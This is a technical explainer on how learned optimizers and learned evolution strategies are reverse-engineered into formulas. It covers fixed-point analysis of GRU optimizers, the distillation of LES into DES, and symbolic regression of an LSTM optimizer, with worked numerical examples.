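With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and a velocity of −0.5, momentum moves the parameter by −0.45 even when the gradient is zero, but the effective learning rate is still 0.1. In RMSProp, the state changes the slope of the update curve but leaves it centred on zero. If s grows fourfold, the effective learning rate halves. Adam combines the two effects. One can therefore plot a learned optimizer's update against the gradient at several states and check whether the curve shifts, changes slope or bends.

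### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Update functions show what the optimizer does at each state, but not how it gets from one state to the next. For that, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, states that the network maps to themselves as long as the gradient stays at some value g\*. They found them numerically, by searching for values of h that bring

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert F(h, g^*) - h\rVert^2$$

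close to zero. They began with g\* = 0. In this case the fixed point is where the state comes to rest once the gradient has vanished.

Close to a fixed point h\*, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

$$F(h, g) \approx h^* + J\,(h - h^*) + b\,g$$

J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the old state affects each number in the new one, and b lists how strongly the gradient affects each of them. With N numbers in the state, this is a system of N equations that all depend on each other. A change of coordinates separates them. Let the columns of U be the left eigenvectors of J, and describe the state by v = Uᵀh. Each coordinate, or mode, then evolves on its own:

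$$v_j^{k+1} = v_j^* + \beta_j\,(v_j^k - v_j^*) + \alpha_j\, g^k$$

where βⱼ is the j-th eigenvalue of J and αⱼ is the j-th component of Uᵀb. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign inside the bracket, but its preceding equation implies a minus, and the difference only affects a constant.) Collecting the constants gives

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j\, v_j^k + \alpha_j\, g^k + \text{const.}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the momentum update. Near a fixed point, any recurrent optimizer of this form behaves like momentum with N velocities, and each eigenvalue acts as the momentum constant β for one velocity. Researchers had already designed an optimizer with several velocities by hand, called aggregated momentum.

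The readout combines the modes into a step. If cⱼ is the readout weight of mode j in the new coordinates, and the parameter stays put when the state is at h\* and the gradient is zero, repeated substitution gives

$$\Delta x^k \approx \sum_j c_j\alpha_j\,\big(g^k + \beta_j\, g^{k-1} + \beta_j^2\, g^{k-2} + \dots\big)$$

This is a closed form for the network's behaviour near the fixed point, with two numbers per mode. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call αⱼ the mode's learning rate, but its size depends on how one scales the eigenvectors. The scale cancels only in the product cⱼαⱼ, so the product is safer to compare across modes.

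### A worked example with two modes

Take an optimizer with two modes, whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and suppose that a single gradient of size 1 arrives, followed by zeros. Each mode starts at 1 and shrinks by its eigenvalue at every step:

| Steps since the gradient | Mode with β = 0.9 | Mode with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
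| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.000001 |

The fast mode loses half of the gradient in one step and has less than 1% left after seven. The slow mode takes between six and seven steps to lose half and 44 to fall below 1%.

The slow mode also responds much more strongly to gradients that keep pointing the same way. If the gradient stays at 1, a mode builds up to 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for the slow mode and 2 for the fast one. If the gradient flips between 1 and −1 at every step, the mode swings between plus and minus 1/(1 + β), which is 0.53 for the slow mode and 0.67 for the fast one. The slow mode's response to a steady gradient is therefore 19 times as large as its response to an alternating one, while the fast mode's is 3 times as large. An optimizer with both modes can react quickly to a new gradient and still build up speed when the gradient keeps its direction.

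Some eigenvalues are complex, and their modes oscillate as they fade. The magnitude of an eigenvalue determines how quickly its mode fades. A mode whose eigenvalue has magnitude 1 never fades, which mattered for one of the four optimizers.

### The four optimizers and their baselines

Each of the four optimizers was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard type of recurrent network, with the gradient as its only input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one for each of four tasks:

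- Linear regression, with randomly drawn problems of the form ½‖Ax − b‖². The loss surface is a simple bowl, and most optimization theory deals with surfaces like it.
- The Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a standard test with a narrow curved valley. Only the starting point varied.
- Two moons, a small artificial classification problem. The optimizer trained a network with three hidden layers and 8,577 parameters.
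- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The optimizer trained a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters on batches of 100 images, so this was the only task with noisy gradients.

The outer loop minimised the average loss over a run of 200 steps and differentiated through the whole run. It made 5,000 updates, which took a few hours on a single accelerator core. For comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on each task, choosing the best of 2,500 randomly sampled hyperparameter settings for each optimizer. The learned optimizer had the lowest average loss on all four tasks, over 64 test problems per task.

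The early steps contribute heavily to the average loss because the loss is largest then. On linear regression, momentum was still improving late in the run, and the learned optimizer won because of its quicker start. The baselines also had constant settings, and the search covered learning rates and decay constants but not schedules or clipping. Some of the learned optimizers' lead may therefore come from standard techniques that could also be added to momentum or Adam, but the paper doesn't test this.

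### Momentum

On the first three tasks, the hidden states of all parameters converged to a single fixed point by the end of a run. Near this point, the states moved mostly along a line, and this movement shifted the update function up or down, as changing the velocity does in momentum. The eigenvalues were consistent with the plots, since only one or two modes had both slow decay and a large learning rate.

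The clearest case is an extra optimizer from an earlier stage of meta-training on linear regression, which performed about as well as tuned momentum. A single mode stood out, and its eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best momentum settings for these problems, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues could also derive analytically. When they ran this mode alone, it reproduced the full network's behaviour almost exactly. The method had therefore turned a recurrent network into a formula, momentum with two known constants. With more meta-training, the network outperformed momentum, and one mode no longer accounted for its behaviour.

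The MNIST optimizer's states, by contrast, could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpreted several of its modes as momentum on different timescales, much like the two-mode example above.

### Clipping and schedules

The update functions flattened for large gradients, as in gradient clipping, but they bent gradually instead of at a sharp corner. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve, so the flattening had little effect. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but noticeable share fell in the flat part, which plausibly keeps the optimizer from taking a huge step when it moves onto the steep walls of the valley.

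On MNIST, once the gradient passed a certain size, the step shrank as the gradient grew, instead of leveling off. This happened in several optimizers trained from different random seeds, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what purpose it serves, if any. It might make the optimizer more robust to outliers, since a batch with an extreme gradient would have less influence than an ordinary one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

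Two of the optimizers, those for linear regression and MNIST, also learned a learning-rate schedule. Practitioners usually write a schedule as a function of the step number, with the rate rising during a short warm-up and then decaying. A GRU that receives only gradients has no step number. To find out how it could still follow a schedule, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed it zeros. The hidden state still moved from its initial value to the fixed point, and the slope of the update function rose and then fell along the way. The state moved in directions that do not affect the readout, so the parameter did not change. Warm-up and decay are known techniques, but this optimizer implements them in a new way, by using the hidden state's remaining distance to the fixed point to track time.

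### Adapting the rate along an S-curve

RMSProp and Adam lower the learning rate of a parameter whose recent gradients have been large. The learned optimizers did so too, but through a different mechanism. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the search for fixed points with the gradient held at various non-zero values. On the first three tasks, each value had its own fixed point, and the points formed an S-shaped curve. The middle of the S corresponds to zero gradient, and its two ends to large positive and large negative gradients.

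All of these points attract the state. If a parameter receives large positive gradients for several consecutive steps, its state drifts towards one end of the S, where the update function is shallower and the effective learning rate is lower. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the effective learning rate rises again.

At the ends of the S, the rate was close to the best learning rate that tuning had found for plain momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this is because momentum has only one rate, which has to be safe for the largest gradient it may encounter. The learned optimizer uses about the same rate when gradients are large, but can use a higher one the rest of the time.

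The S-curve may also affect the learning rate differently from RMSProp. RMSProp squares the gradients, so it lowers the rate whether or not their signs agree. On the S-curve, positive and negative gradients pull the state towards opposite ends. Large gradients that keep changing sign should therefore leave the state nearer the middle, where the rate is higher than it would be under RMSProp. This follows from the geometry, but the paper doesn't test it.

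On MNIST, the line of fixed points seems to serve the same purpose. Moving along it changes the slope of the update function. The eigenvalue for that direction has magnitude 1, so a parameter can keep the rate it has reached after the gradients that produced it have faded.

### Different rates for different layers

The last finding concerns only MNIST. Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged the hidden states separately for the weights and biases of each layer, and the averages followed different paths. Biases had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and among parameters of the same type, later layers had higher rates than earlier ones.

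The optimizer isn't told which layer a parameter belongs to, so it can only distinguish parameters by their gradients. In the later layers, biases had much larger gradients than weights at the start of training, which may be the signal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and the network may be sorting parameters by some other property that varies with depth and type. A simpler reading is that the optimizer has no separate mechanism for layers. If large gradients lower the rate, biases will end up with low rates because their gradients are large. One could test this by giving the optimizer artificial gradients of bias-like size in place of a weight's gradients.

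### How close this comes to a formula

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe individual mechanisms in the four final optimizers but write that they lack "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms combine. They suggest that symbolic regression might extract a compressed optimizer, an approach other researchers later tried. Someone reimplementing the Rosenbrock optimizer from the paper would know that it needs momentum, soft clipping and a learning rate that falls when gradients stay large, but would have to invent the equations that connect them.

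The eigenvalue analysis also applies only near a fixed point. A learned schedule is the path the state takes to get there, so the approximation mostly does not cover it. That path includes the early steps, where these optimizers gained much of their advantage.

Another gap is that the analysis treats the gradient as an external input, when in a real run each step changes the parameter, which determines the next gradient. SGD, for example, has no hidden state and so no eigenvalues of its own, but on the loss ½·30x² with a learning rate of 0.1 it multiplies x by −2 at every step and diverges. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) addresses this stability problem. It applied tools from dynamical systems to learned optimizers on a noisy quadratic loss and led to an optimizer with built-in stabilising features, according to Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) in *Investigation into the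 Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*. The 2022 paper reports that these features improved performance both on the kind of task used in meta-training and on new ones.

### Studies of behaviour

Other studies have mostly examined what learned optimizers do to a model, not their hidden state. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) trained a larger optimizer on about 6,000 tasks and then ran it on the two-parameter loss ½(x − y)², which is zero everywhere on the diagonal x = y. Adam moved to a nearby point on the diagonal and stopped. The learned optimizer moved towards the diagonal and also along it to the origin, as if the loss penalized large parameters. A preference for small parameters makes sense because the outer loop had scored the optimizer on validation loss.

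A plot of the step against the gradient would not show this behaviour, because the gradient is zero on the diagonal. The optimizer can drift towards the origin because it also receives the parameter's value as an input. The single-curve picture works for the GRUs of Maheswaranathan and colleagues because their only input is the gradient. Recurrent rules for reinforcement learning, such as OPEN, also have extra inputs.

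Sobotka and colleagues examined a recurrent optimizer trained on small MNIST networks and asked whether it respects the symmetries of the model. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weight going into a unit and halving the weight coming out leaves the output unchanged. For one incoming weight w₁, one outgoing weight w₂ and no bias, this symmetry implies that the gradients g₁ and g₂ satisfy g₁w₁ = g₂w₂. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so it obeys the same constraint. The learned optimizer's steps mostly violated the constraint more than those of SGD and Adam, and the violation was largest at the start of training, when the loss fell fastest.

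Sobotka and colleagues then added a penalty for such violations to meta-training, and the resulting optimizers were much slower. This intervention is better evidence than the observation that violations and fast progress coincide. But ordinary soft clipping is also enough to break the constraint. Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = 4, g₁ = 4 and g₂ = 1, so that w₁g₁ and w₂g₂ are both 4. If clipping cuts g₁ to 2, the products become 2 and 4. A penalty on violations therefore also discourages clipping and adaptive rates, and the slowdown may come from losing those.

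Two other measurements fit the earlier analysis well. The learned optimizer's steps had fewer extreme deviations from one batch to the next than the gradients it received, as expected from an update function that flattens. Its steps were largest at the beginning and gradually approached Adam's in size, as they would under a decaying schedule. Meta-training had covered runs of 200 steps, and on two of the three network types the loss began to rise again after about 500 steps.

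### VeLO and the optimizers of 2026

The largest learned optimizer is *VeLO*, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation. For each weight matrix or other block of parameters, VeLO runs a recurrent network with 512 hidden units. This network takes summary statistics and the training loss as input and outputs the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the step for each parameter. The recurrent networks for different blocks also exchange signals.

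Metz, Harrison and colleagues recorded the size of VeLO's steps on three models. Step sizes grew quickly at first and then shrank gradually. They differed between blocks by up to six orders of magnitude, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison. So VeLO also learned a warm-up, a decay and separate rates for different parts of the model. But it tracks training progress differently. The user has to supply the total number of training steps in advance, and VeLO computes from it how much of the run remains (*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, 2023). In an experiment on 620 tasks, simply running VeLO past the declared end was the worst way of extending training in 52% of cases.

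Metz, Harrison and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO as an open question, and there still doesn't seem to be a published fixed-point analysis of it. The method would need changes because a fixed point requires constant inputs, while VeLO's measure of progress changes at every step and the state of each block depends on the states of the others.

Some recent designs avoid the difficulty by using a network with no hidden state to decode. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a small non-recurrent network with eight units per layer. Its inputs are three running averages of the gradient with different decay constants, a running average of the squared gradient and a few other statistics. A fixed calculation then scales the network's output to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning-rate schedule. The GRUs had to learn momentum over several timescales and how to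 scale their steps, whereas *Celo2* has both written in by hand. Moudgil and colleagues left out the learned schedule because they blame it for the failure of an earlier version on large models.

The simpler design has not hurt performance. After 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, Celo2 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model better than VeLO or a tuned AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. It trained PPO agents on Atari games about as well as AdamW did, while VeLO stalled at much lower returns. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that, with an improved meta-training procedure, Celo2 beat well-tuned AdamW on every task, although Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, still reached the lowest loss on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

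Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, make the use of memory explicit. Their optimizer stores the average gradient over six or more separate stretches of the past, each up to twice as long as the one after it, and computes the step for a group of up to 256 parameters as

$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

where S_h is the stored average for stretch h and α_h is a coefficient that a network with 37,389 weights chooses afresh at every step. In linearised momentum, the weight on an old gradient follows from the eigenvalues and never changes. Here one can print the coefficients during training and read off how much each stretch of the past contributes.

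Choi and colleagues did this while training a network that classifies the nodes of a graph. The coefficients varied from step to step and differed from the ones that would best reproduce Adam's step. When they switched to Adam after 32 steps, training ended at a loss of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the learned optimizer. The formula for the step is exact and short, but its coefficients come from a network that compares all the stored averages with one another, and Choi and colleagues give no formula for that network.

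## Replacing a learned evolution strategy part by part

In the optimizer by Choi and colleagues, the equation for the step is fixed and a network supplies only the coefficients. Such a rule suits the third route to a formula, which is to replace the network's parts one at a time with constants or short expressions and keep the replacements that do little harm. Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) did this with a learned evolution strategy (LES) in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*. The resulting rule, the Discovered Evolution Strategy (DES), contains no network.

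### What an evolution strategy does

Researchers often use evolution strategies in the outer loop, to meta-train other rules. Here the evolution strategy is itself the learned rule. It trains a model without gradients, by treating the model's weights as a point in space and trying out nearby points. For each dimension it keeps a mean m and a standard deviation σ, which together define a bell-shaped search distribution. One generation has three steps:

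1. Sample N candidates x₁, …, x_N from the distribution.
2. Score each candidate, for example by running a robot with those weights and adding up its rewards.
3. Move the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

The third step uses two equations:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_m)\,m_t + \alpha_m \sum_j w_j x_j$$

$$\sigma_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_\sigma)\,\sigma_t + \alpha_\sigma \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - m_t)^2}$$

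The recombination weights w sum to 1 and set how much each candidate counts. The learning rates α_m and α_σ set how far the distribution moves. If α_m is 1, the new mean is the weighted average of the candidates. If one candidate also has all the weight, the mean jumps to that candidate, which is known as hill climbing. The standard deviation grows when the good candidates lie further from the old mean than σ and shrinks when they lie closer.

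A common hand-written rule gives the best E candidates a weight of 1/E each and the others zero, and holds both learning rates constant. LES keeps the two equations but uses networks to set the weights and learning rates in every generation.

### What the networks compute

Each candidate enters the first network as three numbers: its score in standard deviations above or below the population's average, its rank rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, and a flag for whether it beats the best score so far. Stacked together, these form a table F with N rows. An attention layer turns the table into weights:

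$$w = \text{softmax}\Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{F W_Q W_K^\top F^\top}{\sqrt{8}}\Big)\, F W_V\Big)$$

Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The inner softmax compares each candidate with all the others and assigns each an attention weight. The product F·W_V gives every candidate a single value, and each candidate's output is the attention-weighted average of those values. The outer softmax converts the N outputs into the recombination weights.

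The three matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V hold just 51 numbers. Reordering the candidates reorders their weights in the same way, and the layer accepts a population of any size. It never receives the candidates' coordinates, so it also works in any number of dimensions.

A second small network sets the two learning rates for each dimension, both between 0 and 1. Its inputs are running averages of the mean's movements on three timescales, the same averages in units of σ, and numbers that encode the current generation. The two networks have fewer than 500 weights between them.

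Lange and colleagues meta-trained LES on noisy mathematical test functions with two to ten dimensions, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They then used it to train neural networks with thousands of weights. LES outperformed five standard strategies on eight Brax robotics tasks, averaged over ten seeds. With the smallest of three computing budgets, it beat them on five of seven tasks. The comparison may favor LES somewhat, because Lange and colleagues tuned the learning rates of three of the standard strategies on only one task, Ant, before using them on all eight.

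### Removing one part at a time

LES has two learned parts, so Lange and colleagues tested all four combinations of learned and fixed parts on the Brax tasks with five seeds. For the fixed weights, they divided the total equally among the best half of the population.

| Recombination weights | Learning rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Full LES |
| Learned | Fixed at 1 and 0.1 | No significant loss |
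| Fixed | Learned | Worse |
| Fixed | Fixed | Significantly worse |

The paper describes the losses in performance in words and learning curves but gives no numbers. Testing the two parts together as well as separately was worthwhile, because one part can sometimes make up for the absence of the other. Removing either one alone then does little harm, so both look dispensable.

The learning-rate network was nearly redundant. It varied the rates early in a full run, which helped at that stage, but they soon settled at constant values. The network also sometimes generalised poorly to runs much longer than those in meta-training, a problem that constant rates can't have.

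Only the attention layer remained to be replaced, and the ablation had reduced that task to fitting a curve in one variable. Lange and colleagues drew random scores for 256 candidates from a normal distribution, fed them to the layer and plotted the resulting weights against rank. The points lay close to a curve, and the researchers fitted a formula to it, much as Lu and colleagues did with LPO's heat map.

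### The formula for five candidates

The fitted expression is

$$w_j = \text{softmax}\Big(20\,\big(1 - \text{sigmoid}(\beta\,(\text{rank}_j/N - 0.5))\big)\Big), \qquad \beta \approx 12.5,$$

where the best candidate has rank 1 and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With α_m = 1 and α_σ = 0.1, this completes DES.

The pseudo-code in the same paper scales the ranks slightly differently, from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst. EvoX, a software library of evolutionary algorithms, also uses this version. The table applies this version to five candidates, and its last column gives the weights from the printed equation.

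| Rank | Scaled rank u | sigmoid(12.5(u − 0.5)) | 20(1 − sigmoid) | Weight in the code | Weight from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 19.96 | 0.691 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 19.16 | 0.309 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.958 | 0.84 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.04 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Suppose the search has one dimension, the old mean is 0, and the two best candidates are at 1.2 and 0.5. The code moves the mean to 0.691 × 1.2 + 0.309 × 0.5, or about 0.98. The equation moves it to 1.19, almost to the best candidate. A small difference in scaling the ranks changes the algorithm noticeably with so few candidates, but hardly matters with hundreds. A third version, in the paper's algorithm box, omits the "1 −". Read literally, with rank 1 as the best, it would put nearly all the weight on the worst candidates.

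The formula behaves differently in a large population. With 256 candidates, the best one gets a weight of only about 0.017, and the best quarter share 89% of the total. DES then roughly averages the best quarter, with a gradual cutoff.

The constant β controls how selective the rule is. At β = 5, over two thirds of the weight in a large population goes to the best tenth. As β grows well beyond 12.5, the sigmoid approaches a step at the middle rank, and every candidate in the better half gets the same weight. This limit is the fixed rule that did badly in the ablation.

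LES performed worse in the ablation when its weights were fixed, but most of the drop seems to come from a poor choice of weights rather than from fixing them. DES also fixes its weights for the whole run, since they depend only on rank, and it performs about as well as LES. A still simpler rule, equal weights for the best quarter of candidates, might do just as well, but Lange and colleagues don't report trying it.

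LES varies its weights, but DES leaves this variation out. Early in a run on the Walker2D task, LES sometimes put nearly all the weight on the best candidate and sometimes spread it over several good ones. The fit also used normally distributed scores, so it does not show how the attention layer would behave in other cases, such as when one candidate scores far above the rest.

### How well DES performs

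On the Brax tasks, with 256 candidates and five seeds, DES with β = 12.5 performed similarly to LES, and tuning β improved it further. In a figure caption, Lange and colleagues slightly more cautiously call DES competitive "when sufficiently tuning β". Tuning gives DES an advantage in this comparison because LES has only one setting to adjust, the initial width of the search.

The paper's text compares DES with LES but does not discuss each standard strategy individually. The case that DES beats the standard strategies is therefore mostly indirect, since it relies on LES outperforming them and DES roughly matching LES. The paper also reports LES results on image classification, with five seeds, but it reports DES results only for the robotics tasks.

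### Why the parts could be replaced

The method worked because each network in LES outputs quantities with a known meaning. The attention layer must output N positive numbers that add up to 1, and the other network two rates between 0 and 1. Any expression that returns the same kind of numbers can replace a network, and the two update equations still work. In the GRU optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, by contrast, one can set a hidden unit to zero, but no obvious expression can replace it.

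The drawback is that the designers fixed much of the rule before meta-training began. For example, the mean always moves towards a weighted average of the candidates, and LES can't represent correlations between dimensions. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this limits LES on problems where the best value in one dimension depends on the others.

*Evolution Transformer* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) gives the network much more freedom, letting it directly output the changes to the mean and standard deviation in each dimension. The network has about 300,000 weights. Here it is the student, trained to imitate standard evolution strategies.

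Lange, Tian and Tang also removed parts of the model. Without the inputs that describe the search distribution, it could not imitate several of the strategies properly, but it did not need a part that exchanges information between dimensions. These ablations show which information the model needs, but they don't lead to a formula, because the parts pass each other long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Some attention patterns made sense, such as a focus on the best candidates, but those for the candidates' coordinates could not be interpreted by eye. The researchers write that they "still lack a full mechanistic understanding" of the model.

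### The learned genetic algorithm

A modular design does not guarantee a formula either. *Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of parent solutions instead of a search distribution. It makes children by adding random noise to copies of the parents, with the size of the noise set by a mutation rate, and then selects which children replace which parents. In the learned genetic algorithm (LGA), attention layers with fewer than 1,500 weights in total perform the selection and adjust the mutation rates.

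In the first of two kinds of replacement, Lange and colleagues meta-trained versions with different combinations of learned parts, three runs each. Learned mutation rates were crucial for training neural networks. A learned way of mixing parents made the algorithm worse at training an image classifier, and a learned way of choosing which parents to copy made no significant difference. The best version learned only selection and mutation rates.

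Second, they put LGA's two trained parts into a simple hand-written genetic algorithm. Either part improved it over five runs on each of four tasks. This shows that the parts are useful outside LGA, but they are still networks. DES did the reverse, replacing a network with a hand-written expression.

On a simple two-dimensional bowl-shaped function, Lange and colleagues found that the outputs of both parts of LGA varied roughly linearly with a solution's score. Better children were more likely to be selected, and better solutions got lower mutation rates. The researchers suggest that these relationships could lead to a version of LGA without networks, but they don't write one down, and they describe the mechanisms as "partially opaque".

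Selection is probably harder to write as a formula than the mutation rates. It outputs a table of probabilities, with a row for each parent and a column for each child, from which the algorithm draws at random, whereas DES needed only one curve over ranks. For the mutation rates, one could fit a straight line, replace the attention layer with it and rerun the tests, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

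### Later tests and reuse

No independent comparison of DES with standard strategies seems to have been published. The closest is the benchmark *NeuroEvoBench* by Lange, Tang and Tian (2023), which covers LES and LGA but not DES. They tuned ten algorithms with 50 trials each on nine neural network training tasks, then ran the best settings with five seeds. No algorithm was best overall. The learned algorithms could beat the hand-written ones on single tasks, such as the robotics tasks Ant and Fetch, but appeared to generalise only to a limited extent beyond their meta-training. This weakens the indirect case for DES outside robotics, because that case depends on the strength of LES.

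The recombination weights from DES have been reused in SNES, a standard strategy from 2011. *NeuroEvoBench* offers a simplified version, a softmax of the ranks without the sigmoid, as an option within SNES. EvoX makes the full DES weights, with β = 12.5, the default in its version of SNES. SNES updates its standard deviations with a different equation from DES, so only the weights carry over. Their use as a default shows that developers found them convenient, but it is not evidence that they perform better than the original SNES weights.

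Lange's library, evosax, includes both LES and DES. Its documentation describes them as independent reimplementations that reproduce the official results on a range of tasks, but gives no figures. An error in the library's LES code also shows a practical advantage of the formula. According to evosax's *Releases* (2024), the developers found that the code computed the running averages of past movements incorrectly, and re-ran the meta-training after fixing it. DES does not use those averages and has no trained weights, so the error did not affect it.

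## Automated formula search on a learned optimizer

Lange and colleagues could fit a curve to the attention layer of LES because its weights depended almost entirely on one number, a candidate's rank. A recurrent optimizer's step depends on many past gradients at once, and a function of 20 variables can't be drawn as a curve. Symbolic regression instead uses a program to search for a formula that fits the data. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested using it to turn learned optimizers into formulas, and two years later Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) did so in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*. They called the approach symbolic distillation, with a trained network supplying the data.

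### How symbolic regression works

Ordinary regression starts from a given formula and finds the best constants for it. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. The program stores each candidate as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The tree for

$$g_t + 0.6\,g_{t-1}$$

has a plus sign at the top. One branch ends in the current gradient, g_t. The other leads to a multiplication sign, with 0.6 and the previous gradient below it, so the tree has five nodes.

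The most common kind of search, genetic programming, starts from a population of random trees and improves it over many rounds:

1. **Scoring.** The program evaluates every tree on the data and measures its error.
2. **Mutation.** It makes random changes to promising trees. It might replace the plus sign with a minus, or wrap g_t in a tanh.
3. **Crossover.** It swaps branches between two trees. If g_t + 0.6g_{t−1} and 0.01·tanh(g_t) exchange the branches g_t and tanh(g_t), the results are tanh(g_t) + 0.6g_{t−1} and 0.01g_t.
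4. **Constant fitting.** It keeps the structure of a tree fixed and adjusts the numbers in it to reduce the error. Random changes alone would take a long time to get from 0.5 to 0.6.
5. **Selection.** The better trees survive into the next round.

Zheng and colleagues' pseudo-code covers only mutation. A mutation can change a constant or an operator; add, insert or delete an operator; simplify the expression; or replace the whole tree with a random one. Once a tree reaches the maximum size, the program stops adding to it.

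A larger tree can nearly always fit the data a little better, so the search also needs a measure of complexity. Suppose the data come from momentum with a constant of 0.6, which gives the gradient from i steps ago a weight of 0.6ⁱ, and suppose that successive gradients are independent and equally variable. A formula that keeps only the most recent terms then has the following fit:

| Terms kept | Nodes in the tree | R² |
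|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.994 |

R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y is a recorded output, ŷ the formula's prediction and ȳ the average output. Each extra term adds four nodes and improves the fit less than the one before. Symbolic regression programs, including the widely used PySR, which Miles Cranmer released in 2020, usually return the best formula at each level of complexity and let the user choose, because no row of the table is the correct answer. In the same year, Cranmer and colleagues published a method for extracting formulas from trained neural networks, and Zheng and colleagues took their complexity score from that method. The score depends on the number and variety of operators and the number of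 input variables.

### Recording an optimizer's behaviour

Zheng and colleagues first distilled an LSTM optimizer, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, using a design that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2016. It receives one parameter's gradient and returns that parameter's update. Zheng and colleagues meta-trained it on several copies of LeNet, a small image classifier, and then ran it on a task. At each step, they recorded the last 20 gradients as the input and the LSTM's update as the output. They then fitted formulas to 5,000 of these samples, using a population of 200 formulas and 300 iterations. This took about five hours on an ordinary processor.

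The search could combine 13 operators, including arithmetic, powers and roots, and several S-shaped functions that can limit the size of a step. Some of these operators normally accept only positive numbers, so Zheng and colleagues extended them to negative ones. For example, they take the square root of a number's absolute value and then restore the sign, so the square root of −4 is −2. Anyone who evaluates the formulas with the usual definitions will get different or undefined results.

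The LSTM keeps a hidden state, whereas the formula can use only what is in its 20-step window. The window is long enough for momentum with a constant of 0.6, since gradients older than 20 steps have almost no weight. With the more usual constant of 0.9, those older gradients carry 12% of the total weight, and with 0.99 they carry 82%.

### Recovering optimizers with known formulas

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on five update rules with known formulas before trusting it on a learned optimizer. They used gradients from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The search took 49 seconds to find the exact formula for plain gradient descent, −0.01g_t.

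For momentum with a constant of 0.6, it returned a weighted sum of the last five gradients plus one small extra term, 0.05·asinh(g_{t−5} + g_{t−6}). The function asinh is nearly a straight line for small inputs, so the extra term gives g_{t−5} and g_{t−6} a weight of about 0.05 each. The weights follow the powers of 0.6 closely:

| Steps ago | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
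| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.078 | about 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.047 | about 0.05 |

The R² was 0.97. The search found separate constants for the weights. These constants lie near the powers of a single number, which is how a person would describe momentum, but the search did not find that pattern, so a reader has to notice it.

An artificial test rule shows how a good fit can hide the wrong structure. The true formula was

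$$g_t^2 + g_{t-1} + 2g_{t-2} + e^{g_{t-4}},$$

and the search returned a formula with an R² of 0.98. It recovered the first term almost exactly, but it replaced the exponential with 1 + g_{t−4}, its straight-line approximation near zero. If g_{t−4} is 0.1, the two differ by less than 0.01, but if it is 2, the exponential is 7.4 and the replacement is 3. The recovered formula also puts g_{t−1} and g_{t−2} inside a tanh, which limits their joint effect to 2, while the true rule has no such limit. It even gives a small role to g_{t−9}, which the true rule doesn't use.

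Adam was the hardest of the five. It divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. After 879 seconds, the search found a ratio of this general form, but with extra asinh terms in the numerator and an R² of only 0.89. Zheng and colleagues describe the five tests as faithfully reproducing the known equations, which is fair for gradient descent and nearly fair for momentum, but too generous for Adam.

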